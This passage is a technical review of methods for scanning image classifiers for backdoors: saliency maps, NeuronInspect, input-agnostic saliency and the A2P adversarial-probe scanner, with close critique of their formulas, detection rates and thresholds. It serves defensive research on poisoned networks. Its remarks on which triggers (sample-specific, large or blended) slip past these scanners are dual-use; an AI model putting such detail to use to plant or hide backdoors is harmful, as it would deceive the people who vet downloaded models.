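In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) quantified such a comparison, for shortcuts rather than backdoors. One of their tasks was to estimate a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the training X-rays of children before puberty, so that the network could recognise this class by the tag. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays moved more than 85% of them into this class. This percentage is essentially an attack success rate, and for a normal network it had to be below 10%.

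To compare two maps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. Their results for the hand X-rays were:

| Maps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray with tag: tag-reliant network and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
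| X-ray with tag: normal network and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| X-ray without tag: tag-reliant network and normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The last row describes the scanner's situation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not indicate the tag when the user doesn't know about it. This is easy to accept for guided backpropagation, since the two networks' maps were almost the same. For the other methods the similarity was weak, but a low score doesn't mean that the maps differed where the tag would have been. Two normal networks trained separately may also produce rather different gradient maps, and without a score for such a pair, 0.37 is hard to interpret. Besides, a scanner usually has no clean version of the suspect network for comparison.

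A backdoor could be harder to detect than the tag in maps of clean images. The target class of a backdoored network also has clean training images, so the network has to learn the normal features of that class. If every training X-ray of a class has a tag, the network has less need to learn those features, so its maps of untagged X-rays could change more.

The second row of the table shows how maps could cause false alarms. The normal networks ignored the tag when classifying, yet their maps highlighted it nearly as well as the tag-reliant networks' maps did. On photographs of dogs, the normal network's input gradient matched the ideal map slightly better than the tag-reliant network's did (0.76 against 0.71). This agrees with the finding by Clark and colleagues that maps highlight watermarks whether or not the network uses them, but it conflicts with Abad's study, where the trigger left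 the clean Grad-CAM maps unchanged. The type of map may explain the conflict, since Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps without a warning about hidden signals gave the faulty networks a median rating of 3 and the normal ones a 4. Those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The maps made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the faulty networks. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a particular signal to make maps of images that contain it, for the class it points to, but a scanner cannot do this.

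*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less pessimistic. It proposes a different way to evaluate explanation methods when the signal is unknown, and argues that some of these methods may be effective.

### NeuronInspect: looking for the odd class out

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) compares the classes of one network with each other, so it doesn't need a clean version of the network for comparison. It makes a map for every class on the same clean images and looks for a class whose maps differ from the rest.

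The maps are input gradients with two changes. Huang and colleagues remove the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, because a class's probability can rise merely because the other scores fall. They also discard negative gradients, as guided backpropagation does, to concentrate on pixels that raise the class's score. Each map $M$ then gets two measurements, and a third applies to the maps $M_1, \dots, M_k$ of one class on $k$ images:

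$$f_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i,j} |M_{ij}| \qquad f_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{i,j} |(\nabla^2 M)_{ij}| \qquad f_{\text{persistent}} = \lVert T(M_1) \oplus \dots \oplus T(M_k) \rVert_1$$

The sum of absolute values in $f_{\text{sparse}}$ is the L1 norm. The Laplacian $\nabla^2$ compares each pixel with its neighbours, so scattered dots score higher than a compact patch. With the standard four-neighbour version, four separate pixels of value 1 give $f_{\text{smooth}} = 32$, while a 2x2 block of them gives 16. For persistence, $T$ uses a threshold to turn each map into zeros and ones, and $\oplus$ is the exclusive or. With two images, the result counts the pixels that are bright in only one map. With more images, the formula as printed no longer measures disagreement between the maps, since a pixel that is bright in all of three maps adds 1 and a pixel that is bright in two of four adds nothing.

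Huang and colleagues expect the target class's map to have the smallest L1 norm, because it should highlight only the place where the trigger goes. They call the L1 norm "sparseness", so they describe this map as the "least sparse", which would normally mean a map with bright pixels all over the image. The other two measures are also reversed, with a small value meaning a smooth map for one and a map that stays the same across images for the other.

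A small norm can also come from either a map with one bright spot or a map that is faint everywhere, and the measure cannot distinguish the two unless the maps are first scaled to the same maximum. For example, 16 pixels of value 1 have a norm of 16, and so do 1,024 pixels of value 1/64.

The method takes a weighted sum of the three values and flags unusually small totals, using much the same anomaly index and cut-off as Neural Cleanse.

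On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, NeuronInspect picked the correct target class for square triggers from 1x1 to 4x4 pixels, with indices between 3.64 and 6.67. On the GTSRB traffic signs, Huang and colleagues tried two trigger patterns in two corners at five sizes. NeuronInspect flagged the right class, and no other, in all 20 cases. Neural Cleanse did so in 11. It added a wrong class in two cases, named only wrong classes in two, and found nothing in five. Here are the indices for one pattern in the bottom right corner:

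| Trigger size | Neural Cleanse | NeuronInspect |
|---|---|---|
| 6x6 | 2.82 | 3.21 |
| 8x8 | 2.97 | 4.03 |
| 10x10 | 2.73 | 3.88 |
| 12x12 | 2.44 (also flags a wrong class) | 3.69 |
| 14x14 | 1.89 (finds nothing) | 3.54 |

It was also about ten times as fast, taking 54 seconds for the 43 traffic-sign classes where Neural Cleanse took 557.

These results are good, but they include little evidence about false alarms. Huang and colleagues report only one clean network per dataset, and the one for MNIST scored 1.77, not far below the cut-off. The weights on sparseness and persistence, relative to smoothness, are also ten times as large for the traffic signs as for the digits. A defender with an unfamiliar model doesn't know which weights to use, and the choice could matter because the three measures work much less well separately. In a test on the traffic signs, neither sparseness nor smoothness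 alone found an outlier, and persistence alone found the target along with two wrong classes.

Huang and colleagues attribute the outlying map to a bright spot at the trigger's position, but they don't measure whether the spot is there. One of their experiments suggests that the method can work without it. They covered the entire image with a faint trigger, and NeuronInspect still flagged the target class with an index of 2.24, whereas Neural Cleanse reached only 1.44. A trigger that covers the whole image has no particular position to highlight, so something else must have made the maps unusual. The target class's maps may have been fainter than those of other classes, or less dependent on the content of the image.

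*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a software platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, likewise classifies NeuronInspect as a method that detects a backdoored model without recovering the trigger. It lists Neural Cleanse and TABOR as methods that both detect the model and recover the trigger. A scanner could use NeuronInspect to decide which class to examine first, which on GTSRB would cut the number of classes from 43 to one, but it would still have to search the whole image for that class's trigger.

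### One map for a whole class

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, claim that maps of individual images cannot identify a backdoor if the defender doesn't know the trigger. NeuronInspect is a counterexample as far as detection goes, though not for location. Their alternative is an input-agnostic saliency map, a single picture for each class that belongs to no particular photograph. Starting from a black image, they build up a pattern $\nu$ for the class by repeating these steps:

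1. Draw 128 images and subtract the current pattern from each.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss for the chosen class on each image, and average the gradients.
3. Combine this average with those from earlier rounds to get the next step.
4. Try the step in both directions and keep the one that moves the images further into the class.
5. If the pattern has become too strong, scale it down:

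$$\nu \leftarrow \nu \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\eta}{\lVert \nu \rVert_2}\right)$$

Here $\lVert \nu \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values, and $\eta$ is 30. Without this limit, the optimisation could succeed by making a few components very large, and the pattern would not resemble anything. After 650 rounds, a clean-up stage suppresses the parts that only weakly activate the network's convolutional layers. The whole procedure runs twice.

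Despite its name, this method is closer to trigger inversion than to an attention map, since it optimises one pattern that pushes many images into a class. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it has no mask and no penalty that favours a small area, so the resulting pattern also contains the normal features of the class.

Akhtar and Jalwana applied the method to three backdoored VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet. They report that for each network, the picture for the target class contained recognisable traces of the trigger. In their illustrated example, the network classified any image with a Nike logo as "castle", and the pictures for "castle" showed parts of the logo.

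This is better evidence about the trigger's appearance than about its location. The researchers knew which logo to look for, and they did not compare the position of the traces with the position of the trigger. These positions can differ, since Neural Cleanse reconstructed some triggers in the wrong part of the image. Three networks are also too few to estimate how often the traces appear, and Akhtar and Jalwana say that they did not cover invisible triggers. Each picture takes about 19 minutes on VGG-16, so making one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take roughly 13 days.

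## How does a scanner turn gradients into candidate regions?

A scanner that has only clean images can perturb them before computing a gradient, because this may activate part of the trigger detector. Adaptive Adversarial Probe (A2P), a 2022 method by Wang, Shi and colleagues, first perturbs clean images until the model misclassifies them, then tests whether the errors concentrate in one class. If they don't, it keeps the half of the pixels with the largest loss gradients and perturbs those more strongly. The paper's first version, *Adaptive Perturbation Generation for Multiple Backdoors Detection* (2022), describes a similar procedure with different settings.

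### Why errors might crowd into the target class

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed from the model's gradients, that makes the model misclassify it. A targeted perturbation makes the model predict a class chosen in advance, while an untargeted one makes it predict any class other than the true one, and which class that is depends on the model.

A2P relies on an observation from *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022). They computed untargeted perturbations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a clean network, the perturbed images spread almost evenly over the wrong classes (an even spread would put about 11% in each). On networks with a WaNet backdoor, at least 40% were classified as the target class, whichever of the ten classes that was. They saw the same tendency with other triggers and on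 GTSRB.

Their explanation is that a backdoor leaves behind neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, and that a perturbation designed to raise the loss tends to activate them. They also prove a bound for a linear classifier whose trigger is a fixed pattern $P$ added to the image. If $r$ is the perturbation and $r_P$ its component in the direction of $P$, then

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \;\ge\; \frac{c\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{c^2\ell^2|P|^4 + \left(\ell|P|^2 + \frac{\sqrt{2}K}{e^{\tau}+K}\right)^2}} \qquad c = \sqrt{2}-1$$

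where $\ell$ is the number of poisoned training images, $K$ the number of classes and $\tau$ the margin by which the classifier separates the clean training images. With many poisoned images, the term containing $K$ stops mattering and the right-hand side approaches $c/\sqrt{c^2+1}$, which is 0.38.

The bound is weaker than Mu and colleagues' conclusion that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, since a ratio of 0.38 allows an angle of 67.5 degrees between the two. That ratio is still far above chance, because a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a ratio of about 0.02. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a later extension of the work, adds that the theorem needs a restricted perturbation as well as a certain margin.

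In their experiments, Mu and colleagues chose the perturbation settings separately for each type of backdoor. The type is unknown during a scan, so A2P tries a range of region sizes and perturbation strengths.

### One stage of the search

Each stage has a region, which is the set of pixels the scanner may change, and a budget $B$, which is the most that any pixel may change. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 is a change of 0.031. The first region is the whole image. A stage then goes as follows:

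1. Perturb each clean image inside its region.
2. Average the model's output probabilities over all the perturbed images, which gives one number per class.
3. Compute the anomaly index of these averages. If one class is unusually high, report a backdoor and stop.
4. Otherwise, raise the budget. A2P allows at most three attempts per stage.
5. Rank the pixels of each image by the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image, and keep the top half as the next region.

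The perturbation in step 1 comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and corrects any that go too far:

$$x^{(j+1)} = \Pi_B\Big(x^{(j)} + s\; m \odot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(j)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(j)}$ is the image after $j$ steps, $f$ is the model, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss for the true label $y$. The mask $m$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel in the region with a non-zero gradient changes by the same amount $s$. The operation $\Pi_B$ clips each pixel to within $B$ of its original value and to the valid brightness range.

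As an invented example of the test, a ten-class model might have average probabilities of 0.31 for class 3 and 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 for the rest. The median is 0.085, the median absolute deviation is 0.02, and the index of class 3 is 0.225 / (1.4826 × 0.02) = 7.6. The first version uses a threshold of 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and raises it for datasets with more classes. This is stricter than the cut-off of 2 in Neural Cleanse, and probably has to be, because a scan with six regions and three attempts at each can run the test 18 times on one model, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm.

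A2P is fast because its perturbation is untargeted. It pushes every image away from its own label and records which classes the images end up in, so one run covers all the classes, whereas Neural Cleanse needs a run for each. On a single graphics processor, the first version of A2P processed 10.85 images per second on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.76 for Neural Cleanse. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64x64 images in 200 classes, the rates were 10.19 and 0.38, respectively.

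### The region rule and the budget rule

If $R_i$ is the region of one image at stage $i$ and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the perturbed image, the next region is

$$R_{i+1} = \text{Top}_{\alpha}\big(\nabla_x L(f(\tilde{x}_i), y)\big) \qquad |R_{i+1}| = \alpha\,|R_i|$$

where $\text{Top}_\alpha$ selects the pixels with the largest gradients and $|R_i|$ is the number of pixels in the region. A2P sets $\alpha$ to 0.5 and stops when the region falls below 3% of the image. The first version goes from the whole image to a quarter of it and then shrinks the region in steps to below 1%.

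For the budget, the first version prints the rule $B_i = \max(2B_{i-1}, 1)$. Taken literally, this would jump to a budget of 1 straight away, which lets a pixel take any value. The text describes a budget that starts at 8/255 and doubles until it reaches 1, so the rule must be

$$B_i = \min(2B_{i-1},\, 1)$$

Suppose the budget is 8/255 and no class stands out. The next budget is 16/255. A pixel with brightness 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 could vary between 92 and 108 under the first budget, and can vary between 84 and 116 under the second.

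A2P starts lower, at 4/255. The table shows its regions for a 32x32 image. The budgets in the last column are illustrative and assume one doubling per stage.

| Stage | Pixels in the region | Share of the image | Illustrative budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 100% | 4/255 |
| 2 | 512 | 50% | 8/255 |
| 3 | 256 | 25% | 16/255 |
| 4 | 128 | 12.5% | 32/255 |
| 5 | 64 | 6.3% | 64/255 |
| 6 | 32 | 3.1% | 128/255 |
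| End | 16 | 1.6% | Below 3%, so the search stops |

The listed PGD settings don't fit the larger budgets. Forty steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.04, or about 10/255. A budget of 64/255 therefore makes a difference only if the step size grows with it, or if each stage starts from the previous stage's perturbed images.

### Why a small region needs a stronger perturbation

For small changes, the most that a perturbation can raise the loss is roughly the budget times the sum of the gradient sizes in the region:

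$$\Delta L \approx B \sum_{k \in R} |g_k|$$

Suppose an image has eight pixels with gradients of 8, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 24. If the scanner keeps only the four pixels with the largest gradients, which sum to 20, it needs 1.2 times the budget for the same effect. The gradients of four randomly chosen pixels would sum to 12 on average, and with that sum the scanner would need twice the budget.

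The first version gives a similar reason for ranking pixels by gradient. The test works better when many images are misclassified, and shrinking the region makes misclassification harder, so the scanner uses the gradient to select the pixels that best keep the perturbation effective. This would help the scan even if the selected pixels had nothing to do with the trigger.

Another reason to use a stronger perturbation is that a weak one applied to the whole image can imitate a blended trigger, but not an opaque patch. Painting a white square over grey road of brightness 0.4 raises each pixel it covers by 0.6, or 153/255, far more than a budget of 8/255 allows.

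*Adaptive Perturbation Generation for Multiple Backdoors Detection* reports an experiment that varied the size and budget of the perturbation on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Ten networks were clean, ten had a trigger patch (a 4x4 coloured square in the bottom right corner), and ten had a trigger of Gaussian noise blended over the whole image. With the budget fixed at 8/255, enlarging the perturbed square from 2x2 to 32x32 gradually raised the anomaly index of the blended networks, which became easy to detect above 16x16. The patch networks looked like clean ones at every size. In a second run, with the perturbation kept inside an 8x8 square, the anomaly index of the patch networks rose as the budget increased from 2/255 to 64/255.

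The second result supports using a small region with a large budget, but the 8x8 square was in the bottom right corner, on top of the trigger. The experiment therefore shows that a strong perturbation in the right place activates a patch backdoor, but not that gradients would have found that place. Small regions also activated the blended backdoors in this run, and the paper doesn't explain why.

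### Why too strong a perturbation hides the signal

The A2P paper reports that the signal collapses at large budgets, which is a reason not to skip the schedule and use a large budget on the whole image from the start. The paper's first version says that large-budget perturbations activate specific neurons instead of the backdoor.

The loss function suggests how this can happen. PGD keeps raising the loss after the image leaves its true class, lowering the probability of the true label further regardless of which other class gains. With a small budget, the image can only cross boundaries that are easy to reach, and in a backdoored network the target class's boundary may be one of them. With a large budget, PGD can build convincing features of many ordinary classes, so the shortcut loses its advantage. Strong noise can also hide the original content and push the images into whatever class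 the network associates with noise. The same might happen in a clean network, and the scanner would then report a backdoor that isn't there.

A2P therefore allows large changes only after it has made the region small. By that point, the region has to contain enough of the trigger.

### From Grad-CAM pictures to loss gradients

A2P ranks pixels by the input gradient of the loss for the true label, computed on a clean image that it has perturbed. The paper calls this region rule "attention-guided" and motivates it with the Grad-CAM pictures of trigger-carrying images mentioned earlier, but the algorithm never has such an image. The paper's first version called the same step "gradient-guided", which describes it better.

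For the gradient to lead to the trigger, the loss has to be sensitive to the trigger pixels at that perturbed image. Writing out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows what this requires. If $z_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ and $p_c$ its probability, then

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\,\big(\nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each wrong class contributes in proportion to its current probability. Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.30 and the target class 0.01. At a trigger pixel, the target class's score has a gradient of 5, which contributes 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. At a pixel on the cat's ear, the "dog" score has a gradient of 0.5, which contributes 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. The ear pixel ranks higher, even though the trigger pixel's gradient is ten times as large. If the perturbation had already raised the target class's probability to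 0.5, the trigger pixel would contribute 2.5 and rank far above the ear pixel.

The gradient points to the trigger once an image leans towards the target class. But if most of the images lean that way, their outputs concentrate in that class, and the test in step 3 flags the model before the scanner selects any region. Guidance towards the trigger can therefore only matter when some images lean towards the target class but too few to pass the threshold.

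The detector must also respond to the scanner's changes. The hypothetical detector from the previous section switches on when the total brightness of the 16 pixels in the bottom right corner exceeds 12. On the grey road, the total is 6.4. A budget of 8/255 raises it to 6.9 at most, so the detector stays off and its gradient stays at zero. At the stage with 32 pixels and an illustrative budget of 128/255, the scanner could switch the detector on, but only if at least 12 of the 16 trigger pixels are still in the region. The zero gradient does not help the scanner select them, and a random choice of 32 pixels would include one trigger pixel in every two images on average.

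Real networks don't have such a sharp cut-off, and even weak responses on clean images may change the ranking. The first version detected more than 90% of the patch backdoors on CIFAR-10, although an output test can succeed even when the region contains no trigger pixels.

### When perturbed images avoid the target class

Two studies from 2026 have weakened the premise that untargeted errors favour the target class. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) perturbed CIFAR-10 images on ResNet-18 networks with four types of backdoor. The target class was among those the perturbed images reached least often. For the WaNet backdoor, only 1.03% reached it. They argue that an untargeted perturbation crosses the nearest decision boundary, which for most images is not the backdoor's.

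Differences between the networks may partly explain why this result doesn't match the 40% that Mu and colleagues found. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet and reached a clean accuracy of about 79%, whereas the networks of Mu and colleagues reached about 94%. The WaNet backdoor in Abad and colleagues' networks was also weaker, with an attack success rate of 60% compared with 99.5%. A weaker backdoor can't be the whole explanation, because their patch backdoor worked 97% of the time and the perturbed images didn't favour its target class either. Mu and colleagues could also tune the perturbation for each backdoor, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

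Abad and colleagues also tried targeted perturbations. With a budget of 8/255, these reached the target class for 98% of the images on the network with the patch backdoor, but for only 22% on the network with Input-Aware, a sample-specific trigger. A scanner that used targeted perturbations would again need one run per class. Success would also be hard to interpret because, as Abad and colleagues point out, a targeted perturbation may reach the class through its ordinary features rather than the backdoor.

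In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested transformers on CIFAR-100, where each wrong class would get about 1% of the errors if they were spread evenly. With a blended trigger, 0.2% of the perturbed images were classified as the target class. With patch and WaNet triggers, the share rose to around 5% when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data, but other classes had similar shares. Their CIFAR-10 results were closer to the earlier finding, and they suspect the effect is largely confined to datasets with few classes.

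They also checked whether the perturbations used the backdoor. For each layer, they averaged the change that the trigger causes in the network's activations to get a "backdoor direction", then measured how closely the perturbations followed it. Among images that ended up in the target class, the perturbations followed this direction from the middle layers onwards for WaNet and BPP (an attack that coarsens an image's colour values), but not for the patch. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the difference to the budget of 8/255, which is enough to imitate an invisible trigger but not a visible one.

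This fits the experiment in which patch networks looked clean at 8/255, and it is a problem for region selection. Patches are the triggers with a location worth finding, but in the early stages, when A2P discards most of the image, its perturbations are too weak to imitate a patch. The later budgets are strong enough, but they apply only to the remaining pixels.

### From scattered pixels to a patch

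A2P selects pixels separately for each image. The last 32 pixels may follow the outline of a bird in one photograph and a car's bumper in another, and they don't have to touch. This doesn't hurt the test, which uses only the model's outputs. A positive result gives the defender a suspect class and a set of scattered masks, but not a patch.

A defender could count how often the scanner selects each position across many images, because a box around the pixels selected in one image would be too sensitive to strays. If the scanner kept 32 of 1,024 pixels in each of 400 images, it would select a given position an average of 12.5 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A position kept in 10% of the images would have a count of 40, almost eight standard deviations above that average. If 16 such positions formed a square in one corner, the square would be a good candidate region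 for trigger inversion.

Counting works only if the trigger has a fixed position. For a warp or a sample-specific trigger, the counts might show no compact cluster, even if the test had correctly flagged the model. Ordinary objects also interfere with counting. Photographs usually show their subject near the middle, so central positions would have high counts on a clean network too, and a trigger in the corner would stand out more clearly than one in the centre.

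## How many backdoored models does gradient-guided scanning find, and what does the guidance add?

The A2P paper measures its scan's detection rate on hundreds of backdoored networks trained for the experiment. The networks cover three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet) and four architectures (ResNet-18, VGG19, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-V2). Each combination of trigger type and dataset has 60 backdoored and 60 clean networks, spread evenly over the architectures. Poisoning 10% of the training images gave an average attack success rate above 90%. The scan used 40 test images per class.

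The six types of trigger were white squares in two sizes, blended patterns (Gaussian noise or Hello Kitty) at two levels of transparency, WaNet's warp, and the sample-specific Input-Aware trigger. The table compares A2P with Neural Cleanse and DF-TND, which needs no clean images. Each cell gives the percentage detected on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, in that order.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | DF-TND | A2P |
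|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 90.0 / 100 / 63.3 | 98.3 / 100 / 78.3 | 96.7 / 98.3 / 73.3 |
| Large patch | 73.3 / 91.7 / 18.3 | 91.7 / 90.0 / 41.7 | 93.3 / 93.3 / 48.3 |
| Blended, transparency 0.95 | 58.3 / 93.3 / 80.0 | 56.7 / 58.3 / 51.7 | 98.3 / 100 / 98.3 |
| Blended, transparency 0.9 | 96.7 / 91.7 / 96.7 | 58.3 / 61.7 / 50.0 | 98.3 / 100 / 100 |
| WaNet | 86.7 / 40.0 / 71.7 | 66.7 / 63.3 / 68.3 | 90.0 / 88.3 / 78.3 |
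| Input-Aware | 20.0 / 66.7 / 6.7 | 43.3 / 60.0 / 18.3 | 36.7 / 74.0 / 13.3 |
| Average | 70.8 / 80.6 / 56.1 | 69.2 / 72.2 / 51.4 | 85.6 / 92.3 / 68.6 |

A2P had the best average on every dataset, 12 to 15 percentage points above Neural Cleanse. It still missed most of the Input-Aware backdoors on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and about half of the large patches on Tiny-ImageNet.

### What "accuracy" counts

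The paper calls these percentages detection accuracy, which would normally include the clean networks but seems to exclude them here. If accuracy covered all 120 networks in each test, every result would be a multiple of 1/120, and about half should be odd multiples. But 53 of the 54 individual results are multiples of 1/60. The exception, A2P's 74.0% for Input-Aware on GTSRB, matches no whole number of networks out of 60 and may be a misprint.

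A2P's 13.3% for Input-Aware on Tiny-ImageNet also suggests that the figure excludes clean networks. If it included them, the scan would have been wrong about 104 of 120 networks, whereas calling every network clean would be wrong about only 60. With 104 errors, the AUROC, which is the probability that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one, could not exceed 0.27, but the paper reports 0.691 for this test.

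The percentages are therefore almost certainly the share of backdoored networks that the scan caught. The paper doesn't report how many clean networks the scan flagged at the same thresholds. It cites an average AUROC of 0.958 as evidence that the scan also performs well on clean networks, but that is the average for CIFAR-10 alone, and the mean over the three datasets is 0.939. AUROC also summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't give the false positive rate at the one threshold a defender has to pick.

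It does put a ceiling on the false alarms, provided the researchers computed it from the same anomaly index that they compared with the threshold. Suppose a threshold catches a share $t$ of the backdoored networks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones. Then

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - f(1-t) \qquad\text{so}\qquad f \le \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{1-t}$$

For WaNet on GTSRB, $t$ is 0.883 and the AUROC is 0.989, so $f$ is at most 0.011 / 0.117, or 9%. The lowest upper bounds on $f$ for the other datasets are 27% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on Tiny-ImageNet. The actual rates may be far lower, but a rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 would be compatible with the published figures. At that rate, a defender who scanned 1,000 downloaded models, ten of them backdoored, would get 99 false alarms and eight or nine correct detections.

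### Thresholds that differ by dataset

A2P flags a model when its anomaly index exceeds 3.5 on CIFAR-10, 6.5 on GTSRB or 10.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. *Adaptive Perturbation Generation for Multiple Backdoors Detection* gives no formula for this increase in the threshold. If the researchers chose these values after seeing the indices of their test networks, the detection rates are too optimistic. A defender with a 100-class model would also have to guess the threshold.

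*FreeEagle* (2023), which proposes a rival scanner, uses a stricter procedure. It sets the threshold on 30% of the networks so that at most 5% of the clean ones among them exceed it. It then measures detections and false alarms on the other 70% and averages the results over ten random splits.

The choice of threshold can change how the methods rank. DF-TND caught more Input-Aware backdoors than A2P on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but its AUROC was lower on both (0.681 against 0.830, and 0.638 against 0.691). A2P separated these networks from clean ones better, but many of them scored below its threshold. The paper's set-up gives thresholds for A2P but not for the two baselines, so AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the fairer comparison. A2P also leads on AUROC, averaging 0.939 over the datasets, against 0.843 for Neural Cleanse and 0.826 for DF-TND.

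### Which triggers account for the lead

Guidance towards a region should help most with patches, because they are the only triggers in these tests that sit in one place. The next table shows A2P's lead in percentage points, averaged across the three datasets.

| Trigger | Lead over Neural Cleanse | Lead over DF-TND |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| Large patch | 17.2 | 3.9 |
| Blended, transparency 0.95 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
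| Blended, transparency 0.9 | 4.4 | 42.8 |
| WaNet | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Input-Aware | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 13.0 | 17.9 |

About four fifths of the lead over DF-TND comes from blended triggers, and only 1% from patches. On small patches, DF-TND did better on all three datasets, but only by one, one and three networks out of 60, so the two methods performed almost equally.

A2P's lead over Neural Cleanse is more evenly spread, with patches accounting for 28% of it. Most of that 28% comes from large patches, where A2P was 20 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and 30 on Tiny-ImageNet. Neural Cleanse relies on finding an abnormally small mask, which a large patch does not produce. A2P does not require a small mask, so it could have gained this advantage even with poorly chosen regions.

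Blended triggers probably do not need region selection. A2P's first stage perturbs the whole image before the gradient selects any pixels. This suits blended backdoors, which were easiest to detect with large regions in the earlier region-size test. The untargeted perturbations of Niu and colleagues also favoured the target class without region selection. WaNet triggers may not need it either, because the warp is not confined to one region.

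The A2P paper does not report the stage at which the scan caught each network, so we can't tell whether the guidance contributed to the largest gains. If the scan caught nearly all the blended backdoors in the first stage, the guidance did not contribute to those gains.

### How strong a baseline is DF-TND?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, designed DF-TND for a defender who has the model's weights but no data. It starts from arbitrary pictures, which can be pure noise, and fits a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ to each. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it does not aim for a particular class. It tries to excite neurons in the layer just before the final classifier:

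$$\max_{m,\,p,\,w}\; \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x') - \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $r_i(x')$ is the activity of neuron $i$ on the stamped picture. The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1, so the optimiser can put more weight on the neurons that respond most. DF-TND then computes how much stamping raises each class's score on average across the pictures, and flags the model if the rise for one class exceeds a threshold. The method relies on the unusually strong activity that a trigger causes in some neurons.

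The penalty $\lambda|m|$ favours small masks, which may be why DF-TND did well on patches and poorly on blended triggers. For a companion scanner with the same penalty, Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest trying several values of $\lambda$ when the trigger may be large. In their own tests on ten backdoored and ten clean networks, DF-TND had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.

DF-TND did much worse in the *FreeEagle* experiments, where it caught none of the patch backdoors on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, 23% on GTSRB with GoogLeNet, and 76% on an ImageNet subset with ResNet-50. The researchers suggest that it works better on deeper networks. Depth can't fully explain why it did so much better in the A2P paper, where a quarter of the networks were VGG19s, close relatives of VGG-16. If DF-TND had failed on all of those, it could have caught at most 75% of the small patches on CIFAR-10, but it caught 98.3%.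 The implementation, the triggers or the thresholds must also have differed.

Neural Cleanse was more consistent. In the FreeEagle tests it detected 90% of the patch backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 100% on GTSRB, the same rates the A2P paper reports for small patches. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that it detected only 26 of 40 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and wrongly flagged 18 of 40 clean ones. All three groups were comparing these baselines with their own methods. The near-tie on small patches therefore depends heavily on how well the A2P researchers' version of DF-TND worked.

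### Guided against random regions

The A2P paper tests the effect of the guidance on 80 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, 40 with a patch backdoor and 40 clean. The researchers scanned each network twice with the same budget schedule, keeping the half of the pixels with the largest gradients in one scan and a random half in the other. The guided scan caught more of the backdoored networks, and its results on the clean ones were more stable. The paper shows the rates only in a chart and describes the margin as large.

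This is good evidence that ranking by gradient beats random selection for this type of backdoor, but much weaker evidence that the gradient finds the trigger. High-gradient pixels help keep a perturbation effective regardless of where the trigger is, so a guided scan could count more misclassified images even if its region contained no trigger pixels.

Measuring how many of the selected pixels lay inside the trigger would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers placed the triggers themselves, so they could have measured this overlap, but the main text doesn't report it. They could also have excluded the trigger's pixels from the guided scan. If detection had stayed equally high, the benefit would have come from stronger perturbations, not from locating the trigger.

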